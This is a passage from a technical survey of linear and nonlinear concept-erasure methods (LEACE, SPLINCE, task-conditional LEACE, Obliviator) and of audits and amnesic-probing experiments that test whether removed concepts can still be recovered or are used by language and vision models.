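| (−1, −1) | Second | 0 | −0.79 |
| (−1, −3) | Second | 1 | −0.53 |
| (1, −3) | Second | 2 | 1.32 |

LEACE preserves every sign, so the frozen task classifier is still right in all six cases. Both concept classes have a mean of zero, as the guarantee requires. But anyone who knows the task label can still determine the concept. Among the three cases with a positive task label, the first class has values of 0.79 and 0.53 and the second has 1.32, so a threshold of 1 separates the two classes perfectly. A threshold of −1 does the same for the cases with a negative task label.

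*Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage, meaning that the activations reveal something about the concept beyond what the task label already reveals. Its main theorem shows that no cleverer linear edit could have avoided the problem while keeping the concept hidden overall. Suppose that an edit did hide the concept within each task group, in the sense that both concept classes had the same mean activation there. Call these means m₁ for one task label and m₀ for the other. If a share π₁ of the first concept class and a share π₂ of the second have the task label with mean m₁, the overall class means are

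π₁m₁ + (1 − π₁)m₀ and π₂m₁ + (1 − π₂)m₀

The difference between them is

(π₁ − π₂)(m₁ − m₀)

Hiding the concept from linear probes across the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. If the labels are associated, π₁ and π₂ differ, so m₁ and m₀ must be equal. The two task groups then have the same mean, and no linear probe can predict the task better than a constant guess. In the example, π₁ is 2/3 and π₂ is 1/3, so any edit that guards the concept both overall and within each task group also removes the linear task signal.

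This proof assumes much less than the one by Kumar and colleagues. It requires only that both labels are binary and associated with each other, and makes no assumptions about margins, separate features or how a probe was trained. A similar conflict arises if an edit makes the activations completely independent of the concept, because any nonlinear information about the task must then come with leakage within task groups.

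In this example, the task values of the two task groups were 2 apart before the edit. After LEACE, they are 1.32 apart where the task and concept labels agree (averaging 0.66 and −0.66) and 2.63 apart where the labels disagree. LEACE cancels the difference between the concept classes by making the most common combinations, those where the labels agree, harder to tell apart.

### Keeping the task's covariance

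Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed SPLINCE to protect the task. SPLINCE is the smallest edit P that satisfies two conditions. The first, shared with LEACE, is PG = 0, where G holds the activations' covariances with the concept. The second is PH = H, where H holds their covariances with the task, so the edit leaves these unchanged. Both conditions can be met as long as none of the task directions in H lies entirely within the directions that PG = 0 removes.

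In the six-point example, SPLINCE gives the three points in the first class task values of 0.9, 0.6 and −1.5. It keeps the mean of each task group at its original value of 1 or −1, whereas LEACE shrinks it to 0.88 or −0.88. As the theorem about the conflict implies, the concept can still be read within each group, using a threshold of 1.2 in the positive group and −1.2 in the negative group.

Holsteg and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions whether the edit used SPLINCE or LEACE. Both methods remove the same directions and differ only in where they map what remains, so an invertible linear map converts one set of edited activations into the other, and the retrained classifier can compensate for it. SPLINCE can therefore improve on LEACE only if the classifier is frozen or is retrained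 with such a penalty.

They tested the second case on biographies, where the task was to identify professors and the concept was gender, and on online comments, where the task was to detect toxicity and the concept was language. They varied how strongly the task and the concept were associated in the training data, then tested on data with no association. The stronger the association in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE, both overall and on the worst-performing combination of task and concept labels.

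For the frozen case, they edited the last layer of three Llama language models, which then continued prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how much the odds of *he* over *she* depended on stereotypes about a profession and on factual gender, which distinguishes *waiter* from *waitress*. A ratio of 1 means no dependence. For stereotypes, the ratio fell from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.8 and 0.9 with either method. For factual gender, which they wanted to keep, the ratios were:

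| Model | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in every model. But it increased the signal by more than half in the two Llama 2 models, so preserving a covariance did not keep their behaviour unchanged. Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort activations substantially, that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

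### Erasing the concept within each task group

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes the other repair, task-conditional LEACE, which gives up the overall guarantee. The method computes the covariance between the activations and the concept separately for each task label, then makes the smallest edit that sets these covariances to zero. With two task labels, it removes at most two directions. The researcher needs task and concept labels to compute the edit, but not to apply it.

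In the six-point example, the concept varies only along the second axis within each task group. Task-conditional LEACE therefore maps every activation with a positive task label to (1, 1/3) and every activation with a negative task label to (−1, −1/3). The activations now differ only by task label. A probe can still predict the concept correctly in four of the six cases, but only because the concept and task labels are associated.

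The main test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Suppose the hospital wants to share activations so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing whether a patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. The two are closely associated. In this collection, 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers computed activations with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs, and measured these AUROCs on images from patients whose data they had not used to fit the edits or the probes:

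| What the probe predicts | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The third and fourth rows use the better of a linear and a nonlinear probe, chosen on separate validation data. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, so the activations still revealed something beyond the diagnosis. The results across all images could hide this, because the probe's AUROC there was only 0.804, lower than the 0.886 achieved by predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone.

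LEACE also made pneumothorax much harder for a linear probe to detect, and about 73% of the loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as the theory predicts when pneumothorax and tubes commonly occur together. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss in linear performance and left about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

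Some of that leakage reflects sampling error, because only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax. To separate the two causes, the researchers also fitted the edits to the same activations they released. After LEACE, a linear probe given the diagnosis still reached AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. After task-conditional LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483, close to guessing. On the same radiographs, SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear probes, as expected from their shared directions.

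To see whether the results generalised, the researchers used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with attributes such as smiling. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, one as the task and the other as the concept, on activations from four image networks. After LEACE, probes could still predict the concept among images with the same task label, with average AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of this performance came from nonlinear probes, against which LEACE is not guaranteed to work. For one network, a linear probe given the task label had an average AUROC of 0.58 across all pairs and 0.62 across the most strongly associated third.

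For the most strongly associated third of pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear performance loss that LEACE caused on comparisons between images with different concept labels. It made almost no difference for the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE for the most weakly associated pairs, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The researchers had predicted an average improvement over all 85 pairs, but the results did not support this after they corrected for the number of tests. The evidence therefore supports changing the method only for strongly associated labels, and the only realistic example so far is a single pair of labels from one hospital.

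## Audits of what can still be recovered after removal

Suppose that, after an edit, each activation is a single number. In one class it is −1 or 1, and in the other it is −3 or 3, with both values equally common in each class. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the activations are linearly guarded, and a logistic probe trained on all four cases assigns a probability of 50% to each class in every case. But the absolute value still separates the classes perfectly, because it is 1 in one class and 3 in the other.

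An audit looks for leftovers like this by testing the edited activations with a method other than the probe or formula used to make the edit. Gonen and Goldberg did an early audit in 2019 on word vectors that other researchers had edited to reduce gender bias. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) summarises their finding that distances between the edited vectors still revealed gender, so the edits had only stored it in a less obvious way. If words with similar gender associations also resemble each other along many other directions, removing one direction barely changes these distances, and the words stay in their old clusters.

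### Adding features with a kernel

One response is to add nonlinear features before removing the concept. In the example above, x² is always 1 in one class and always 9 in the other, so a linear method applied to the pair (x, x²) would detect the difference and remove it. Kernel methods extend this idea by using a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two activations. Choosing a kernel implicitly adds a large set of nonlinear features, and the method then removes the concept linearly from those features.

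Ravfogel and colleagues built a kernel version of R-LACE in 2022, and Shao and colleagues built a kernel version of spectral attribute removal. According to *LEACE*, both groups found that an edit fitted with one kernel protected poorly against probes that used a different one.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why. A kernel method stops linear probes in one feature space, but an attacker can still look for nonlinear patterns in that space. For example, suppose one class takes the values −7, −1, 1 and 7 equally often, and the other takes −5 and 5 equally often. The mean of x is 0 in both classes and the mean of x² is 25 in both, so no linear probe on (x, x²) beats a constant guess. But x² is always 25 in the second class and either 1 or 49 in the first. A probe that can also use x⁴ can compute (x² − 25)²,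 which is 576 for the first class and 0 for the second, so it classifies every point correctly.

### A linear classifier with several classes

An attacker may not need a kernel or a hidden layer. In the four-cluster arrangement from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, where opposite quarters of the plane have the same concept label, a linear classifier with one class per quarter is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues gave its classes the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Placing one activation in each quarter gives these scores:

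| Activation | Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Every column averages 0 for A and 0 for B, so the scores hide the concept from a linear classifier as well as the activations do. But the classifier predicts the class with the highest score, and picking the highest is a nonlinear step. The prediction is class 1 or 3 for every A and class 2 or 4 for every B, so a second linear classifier given only the predictions can recover the concept perfectly. Earlier researchers, including Ravfogel, had assumed that a linear layer after the edit could not leak the concept in this way.

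The trick fails with only two classes, because a second classifier that receives a yes-or-no answer can only repeat it, reverse it or ignore it, and one linear rule applied directly to the activations could do the same. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for a binary concept and for classifiers that round every probability to one of two fixed values. They also proved a bound in terms of accuracy. For example, if the two values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier predicts them with more than 52% accuracy, the share of "yes" answers from any linear yes-or-no classifier can differ by at most four percentage points between the two groups.

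They tested both cases on BERT's activations for short biographies, after removing gender with R-LACE. For 15 random pairs of professions, the predictions of ordinary profession classifiers revealed little about gender. For the case with more classes, they trained the two stages together to predict gender, letting the first stage sort the biographies into any categories that helped. With four to eight categories, the second stage recovered almost all the information about gender. These categories were not professions, so the experiment doesn't show that a normal profession classifier would reveal as much, but it does show that a very small network could still recover the information.

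### Retraining the profession classifier

In the LEACE experiments on the same biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured leakage by its effect on how well a classifier identified women's and men's professions. For each profession, they calculated the gap between the true positive rates for women and men. For nurses, this is the difference between the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses whom the classifier correctly identifies as nurses. They then took the root mean square of the gaps across professions.

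| | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Before LEACE | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its proportion of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but also brought back about 65% of the gap that LEACE had removed. The paper describes fitting both classifiers to the edited activations but calls only the second a refit, so Belrose and colleagues presumably trained the first on the original activations.

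They do not explain why the gap returned, but it compares women and men within a profession, where LEACE guarantees nothing. A classifier refitted to distinguish the 28 professions can use any differences that remain there. The lower figure is therefore relevant to a company that edits activations and keeps its old classifier. If the company passes the edited activations to others, they will probably train their own classifiers, so the higher figure is the better guide.

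### Edits that write the labels into the data

Johansson studied what happens when someone fits a projection to a whole dataset and then publishes the edited data. One such method, mean projection, removes the direction between the two class means. After this edit, one can hold out an activation, compute the class means from the rest, and assign the held-out activation to the class with the nearer mean. Johansson proved that this assignment is always wrong, unless the activation lies exactly at the mean of its class.

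A dataset of four numbers illustrates this. After the edit, class A contains 0 and 2 and class B contains −1 and 3, so both have a mean of 1. If 2 is left out, the mean of A becomes 0 while the mean of B is still 1, so the rule assigns 2 to B. If 3 is left out, the mean of B becomes −1, and the rule assigns 3 to A. The other two numbers are also misclassified when they are left out.

In general, let an activation x belong to a class with n members and mean c. Without x, the mean of the class is (nc − x)/(n − 1), and

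x − (nc − x)/(n − 1) = [n/(n − 1)] (x − c)

The distance from x to its own class's mean has therefore grown by a factor of n/(n − 1), while the other class's mean is still at c. In a class of 1,000, the factor is only 1.001, but that is enough to make every answer wrong. An attacker who knew all the labels except one could work out the last by reversing the rule's answer. The proof depends only on the two class means being equal, so it also covers LEACE fitted and applied to the same data.

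Johansson then tested INLP on product reviews labelled as positive or negative, representing each review either by its word counts or by a BERT activation. He trained new probes on part of the edited data and tested them on the rest. Their accuracy fell far below 50% after a few rounds, whereas it would have been about 50% if the edit had made the representations independent of the labels. With word counts, accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately. With BERT, the drop took more rounds, especially for larger datasets. In the edited data, a review's nearest neighbour tended to have the opposite label.

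This pattern makes it possible to recover the labels without knowing any of them. Johansson used anti-clustering, which, unlike ordinary clustering, divides the data into groups whose members are as different from one another as possible. The two groups often matched the positive and negative reviews exactly, particularly when the activations had many more dimensions than there were reviews. The method even worked on random numbers with random labels, where there had been nothing to remove, because the projection itself had added information about the labels to the data.

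Some audits would miss this. Johansson also computed a standard statistic that measures how much two groups differ overall. It fell steadily with each round of INLP, as if sentiment were disappearing, while the individual activations were becoming more informative about it. Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting the projection to data set aside for that purpose and publishing only the rest. Johansson considers projection suitable for its original purpose, stopping a trained model from relying on a concept.

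### Auditing on old data and new data

A common audit is to train a linear probe on the edited activations and check that it does no better than chance. If these are the same activations used to fit LEACE, the probe will always perform at chance. The edit makes their class means exactly equal, so the best logistic probe gives every activation the same probability, and its AUROC is 0.5. This result confirms that the software calculated the edit correctly, but it doesn't show whether a nonlinear probe could recover the concept or whether the edit works on other data.

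On new activations, the class means are only approximately equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives that, for a concept with a strong linear signal, the squared length of the leftover difference after whitening tends to be proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to fit the edit.

To measure the effect on the CelebA photographs, the researchers fitted LEACE to one group of people, trained attackers on a second group and tested them on a third. They averaged the results over the 85 pairs of attributes for each of the four networks. Together with Johansson's experiments, this gives three different results for linear probes, depending on the data:

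| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the data used to fit the edit | The same data | Exactly chance |
| Part of the data used to fit the edit | The rest of that data | Below chance |
| New data | Other new data | AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 |

Only the last result comes from activations that were not used to fit the edit. On those activations, a linear attacker did slightly better than guessing, and a nonlinear attacker reached AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.903. An audit that used only the first row would have reported 0.5 for all four networks.

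### Methods that try to stop nonlinear probes

In 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* described removing nonlinear information as largely an open problem. Akbari and colleagues audited five earlier methods alongside their own, Obliviator. They tried to recover the removed concept from each edited dataset with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy any of them achieved, which is a stricter test than choosing one classifier in advance.

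The tests used biographies, with gender as the concept to remove, and two sets of tweets, with the writer's race as the concept. One setting used BERT fine-tuned for the main task and gave the removal methods the task labels where possible. After the best earlier method was applied, attackers could still recover the concept with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. With an unmodified BERT and no task labels, the margin for the best earlier method was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator brought the margin close to zero in every case.

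LEACE makes the covariance between each feature and the label zero. Obliviator tries to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the label, using the large families of functions that kernels provide. In the opening example, x has no covariance with the class but x² does, so HSIC would be positive. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent, in which case no probe can predict one from the other.

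No formula gives the best edit, so Obliviator trains a series of small networks. Each network lowers the HSIC between the activations and the concept while keeping the activations related to their original values and, if labels are available, to the main task. After each network, a second step rearranges the activations to make the useful information easier for the next network to preserve. Akbari and colleagues could therefore measure how much accuracy on the main task fell with each further reduction in leakage.

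The loss of accuracy varied with the language model. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Obliviator hid gender in the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions when it had the profession labels. The loss was larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and not necessarily an unavoidable link between them. In a separate test on tweets, the loss grew as they made race and sentiment more strongly associated in the sample, which fits the earlier results on correlated concepts.

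Zero HSIC would guarantee independence if it held for the true distribution of activations, but Obliviator minimises an estimate from a sample, and its training may stop short of the minimum. The evidence that it hides a concept is therefore that the classifiers Akbari and colleagues tried failed to recover it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims to provide provable nonlinear protection with an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and reconstructs them. Its guarantees hold under stated conditions on the whole population. Whether an edit trained on a finite sample comes close to meeting those conditions still has to be tested.

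### How much a perfect edit can keep

Replacing every activation with zeros would defeat all attackers, but the result would be useless. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information an edit can keep if it removes a concept completely. Let R be the original activation, R′ the edited one and C the concept. Perfect erasure means that I(R′; C) = 0. Because the edit sees only R,

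I(R′; R) = I(R′; C) + I(R′; R | C) = I(R′; R | C) ≤ H(R | C)

A perfect edit can therefore keep at most H(R | C) bits of information about the activation, which is the uncertainty that remains once the concept is known. In the opening example, the four activations are equally likely, so H(R) is 2 bits. Knowing the class leaves two possibilities, so H(R | C) is 1 bit, and a perfect edit can keep at most half the information.

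An edit can reach this limit here by sending −1 and −3 to −1, and 1 and 3 to 1, which keeps the sign and discards the size. Each class then consists of −1 and 1 in equal proportions, so no probe can separate them. A linear edit could not do this, because multiplying by a number and adding a constant either makes all four activations identical or keeps all four distinct. The paper also gives a limit for partial erasure, under which an edit that kept 1.5 of the 2 bits would have to leave at least half a bit of information about the class.

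The edit works because each class has two activations with 50% probability each, so each activation in one class can be paired with one in the other. If one class had probabilities of 90% and 10% instead, no pairing would match. Perfect erasure would still be possible, but the edit would have to choose the output for some activations at random, and it would lose more information. Finding the best random assignment between two distributions is computationally hard in general, so the researchers use an approximation.

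The proofs assume that the number of possible activations is finite, that each activation occurs with only one value of the concept, and that the researcher knows the probability of each activation. In tests on artificial data that met these conditions, the edit reached the theoretical limit when the classes had matching distributions. LEACE and INLP left much of the concept recoverable, and two earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost most of the other information.

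For real data, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. They removed gender from GloVe word vectors, and religion from OpenAI's vectors for online comments. Their edit left less recoverable information about the concept than the other methods. But they measured this with a classifier, whose score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so even a score of zero would not have confirmed perfect erasure.

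Knowing the distribution is a demanding requirement, because to send −3 and −1 to the same place, the edit has to treat them as members of different classes, which means recognising the concept in the activation. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, an activation could carry the concept in encrypted form. Someone with the key could read it, but nobody else could find it or design an edit to remove it selectively.

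### What a passed audit shows

A probe that predicts a concept on new data better than chance proves that information about the concept remains after removal. A probe that does no better than chance only gives a lower bound of zero, so anywhere from none to all of the information may remain. In the opening example, a linear probe recovers none of the 1 bit that the activations carry about the class.

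When classifiers fail to recover a removed concept, the strength of that evidence depends on which classifiers were tried and what data they had. If one linear probe fails on the data used to fit the edit, three more failing on the same data add no evidence. The evidence is stronger if the audit includes several kinds of nonlinear classifier, with many labelled examples and activations that were not used to fit the edit. If the concept is correlated with the main task, giving the classifiers the task label also makes the test stronger. Even after all of these fail, a classifier that wasn't tried may still recover the concept.

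## Interventions on running models: does the model use the concept?

In an audit, researchers train new classifiers on edited activations. To test whether the network itself uses a concept, they instead pass the edited activations back into the frozen network and check whether its output changes.

### Amnesic probing

If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less accurately when its activations no longer carry part of speech. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this idea in four steps:

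1. Run sentences through BERT up to a chosen layer and collect the activations.
2. Use INLP to remove a concept, continuing until a linear classifier scores within one percentage point of always giving the most common label.
3. Pass the edited activations through the rest of the network.
4. Compare BERT's word predictions with those it made before the edit.

They began with the last layer, where the only remaining step converts each activation into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

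Almost any large edit to a model's activations would lower its accuracy, so a drop after removing a concept isn't enough to show that the model uses the concept. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. The first removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this did as much damage as removing the concept, they counted the result as no evidence of use. The second restored the concept by attaching 32 numbers identifying the correct label to each edited activation, then retraining the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovered, the missing label was enough to account for the damage.

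The table shows their results for six concepts, as percentages. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because its input included the words it was predicting. The last three columns show its accuracy after each edit.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Concept removed | Random directions removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
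| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing the 12-tag version of part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is much less informative, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage.

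By contrast, removing information about where phrases begin and end slightly improved BERT's predictions, even though probes could detect these boundaries far better than chance. Across the six concepts, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the concept hurt BERT's predictions (p = 0.87), but six concepts are too few to rule out a substantial correlation. Still, the phrase boundary results show that a probe can detect information in a layer even when the rest of the network doesn't depend on that information.

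The control that gives back the part-of-speech label is weaker than it may seem. Removing 585 random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%, so removing that many directions probably destroys much more than part of speech. Yet after INLP removed 585 directions, giving back the label and retraining raised accuracy to 92.7%, so some of the recovery probably came from the retraining. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a full recovery doesn't prove the edit removed only the concept.

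### Hidden words and earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word hidden, as in BERT's main task. Removing the 12-tag version of part of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 55%. For grammatical relations, INLP removed everything in the activations, and accuracy was 4.67% both with INLP and with random removal. By the researchers' own rule, this result is not evidence that BERT's last step uses grammatical relations.

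Removing part-of-speech information affected some kinds of words much more than others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced *and* with *rotate*, and *of* with *say*. In 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times afterwards. These errors are better evidence than the overall drop in accuracy that BERT uses part of speech, because a network that has lost this information should confuse words of different kinds.

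The results also depended on the layer. With hidden words, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. Removing phrase boundaries had the most effect in the middle layers (5 to 7), though the effects were small. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. A null result at one layer is evidence only about the computation after that layer.

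A null result can be misleading even for that computation, because BERT's later layers are nonlinear and can make a concept that INLP removed linearly readable again. Using unmasked input, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on the layers above. Those probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the removal.

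### A smaller edit points to a different layer

INLP is a poor tool for amnesic probing because it removes so many dimensions. Kumar and colleagues also showed that it could disable classifiers that never used the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that INLP makes random changes to the activations. They found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way, which makes amnesic probing more useful for explaining behaviour.

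Belrose and colleagues had already repeated part of the BERT experiment in *LEACE*. They removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time, with the words visible. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

The effect of INLP peaks at layer 6, in the middle of the network, probably because of how much INLP removed rather than because part of speech matters most at that layer. The random control in this experiment removed 18 directions, which suits LEACE but is far too few for a comparison with INLP. Elazar and colleagues had used a control as large as the INLP edit and subtracted its effect. For visible words, they also found the largest effect at layer 11, where removing part of speech lowered the score by 41 points more than removing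 random directions did.

### Removing a concept from every layer

Later layers can restore a concept that was removed at an earlier one, so researchers who edit only one layer may underestimate how much the network uses the concept. Repeating INLP at every layer would destroy the network's output, but LEACE makes smaller changes. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer.

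They fitted the edits one layer at a time, rather than all from the original network, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. They fitted LEACE to the first layer's input, edited those activations, passed them through the layer, fitted the next edit to the result, and repeated this to the end of the network.

They used the method to remove part of speech, as labeled by an automatic tagger, from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. For each family, they fitted the edits on about four million tokens of text and measured the models' predictions on another four million. The table gives the loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text (lower is better). The last column shows the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

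| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Spectral removal | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Both methods of removing part of speech severely damaged the models, while removing random directions had almost no effect on most of them. Belrose and colleagues concluded that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

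How heavily a model seems to rely on a concept depends on the method used to remove it. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits and spectral attribute removal raised it by 2.55 bits. Both methods hide the concept completely from linear probes, so the 1.51-bit difference comes from how they treat everything else in the activations, not from how much the model relies on what those probes could read. Unlike LEACE, spectral removal doesn't adjust for correlations between features. A researcher who had tried only spectral removal would have reported an effect about two and a half times as large as the one found with LEACE.

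The figure for LEACE may also be too high. In Pythia 12B, the loss after LEACE was higher than the loss from predicting tokens by frequency alone. Losing part of speech would not by itself make predictions with context worse than predictions without it, so the edited activations probably caused errors in the later layers. The random control does not rule this out, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the activations vary along them. On the other hand, LEACE leaves nonlinear information about part of speech in place, so the model might depend on the concept in ways this experiment can't detect.

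Belrose and colleagues recommended testing the method on concepts much narrower than part of speech and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Part of speech affects almost every prediction a language model makes, and it is hard to tell from the overall loss which predictions went wrong.

### Measuring what an edit changed

Elazar and colleagues described the ideal edit as complete, meaning it removes all of the concept, and selective, meaning it leaves everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) turned these two requirements into scores. Selectivity here is a property of the edit, not of the probe as in Hewitt and Liang's work.

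They also compared removal with counterfactual edits, which replace one value of a concept with another. For example, in "the boy with the keys locks the door", a counterfactual edit would make the activation encode a plural subject, as if the sentence had begun with "the boys". If BERT uses that information, it should now give *lock* a higher probability than *locks*.

To score an edit, they train validation probes on unedited activations, using different sentences from those used to fit the edit. They then apply these probes to the edited activations. For a counterfactual edit, completeness is

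completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's probabilities and the target

The target gives a probability of 1 to the new value. The distance is total variation, which for a concept with two values is the difference between the two probabilities of either value. For removal, the target is an equal probability for every value, and the researchers rescale the distance so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1. For two values, this means doubling it. Selectivity measures how little the probe's probabilities change for a different concept:

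selectivity = 1 − (distance between the probabilities before and after) / (largest possible distance)

If a validation probe gives a plural subject a probability of 0.9 after a counterfactual edit, the edit's completeness is 0.9. If the probe gives a singular subject a probability of 0.7 after a removal edit, that edit's completeness is 1 − 2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.6. Suppose another probe predicts whether the noun just before the verb is singular or plural, and the counterfactual edit lowers its probability for plural from 0.8 to 0.6. The largest possible change is from 0.8 to 0, so the edit's selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75.

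The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The harmonic mean of the two scores is about 0.82 for the counterfactual edit in the example. It is close to zero if either score is, so an edit that does nothing scores poorly even though it is perfectly selective.

### Removal compared with counterfactual edits

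Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with a hidden verb. The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other concept was the grammatical number of a noun between the subject and the verb. They removed the target concept with INLP and R-LACE, and used AlterRep for a linear counterfactual edit. AlterRep trains the same series of classifiers as INLP and deletes the components along the classifiers' directions, but then puts them back on the side of each boundary that corresponds to the new value.

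The other three methods each train a small nonlinear probe, then change the activation until the probe predicts the new value, keeping the change to each number in the activation within a set limit. FGSM makes the change in one step, PGD makes it in 40, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

These are the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
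|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep had by far the highest score, although it used the same classifiers as INLP. It led only in the last three layers, while the three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9. INLP and R-LACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer. With every method, stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective.

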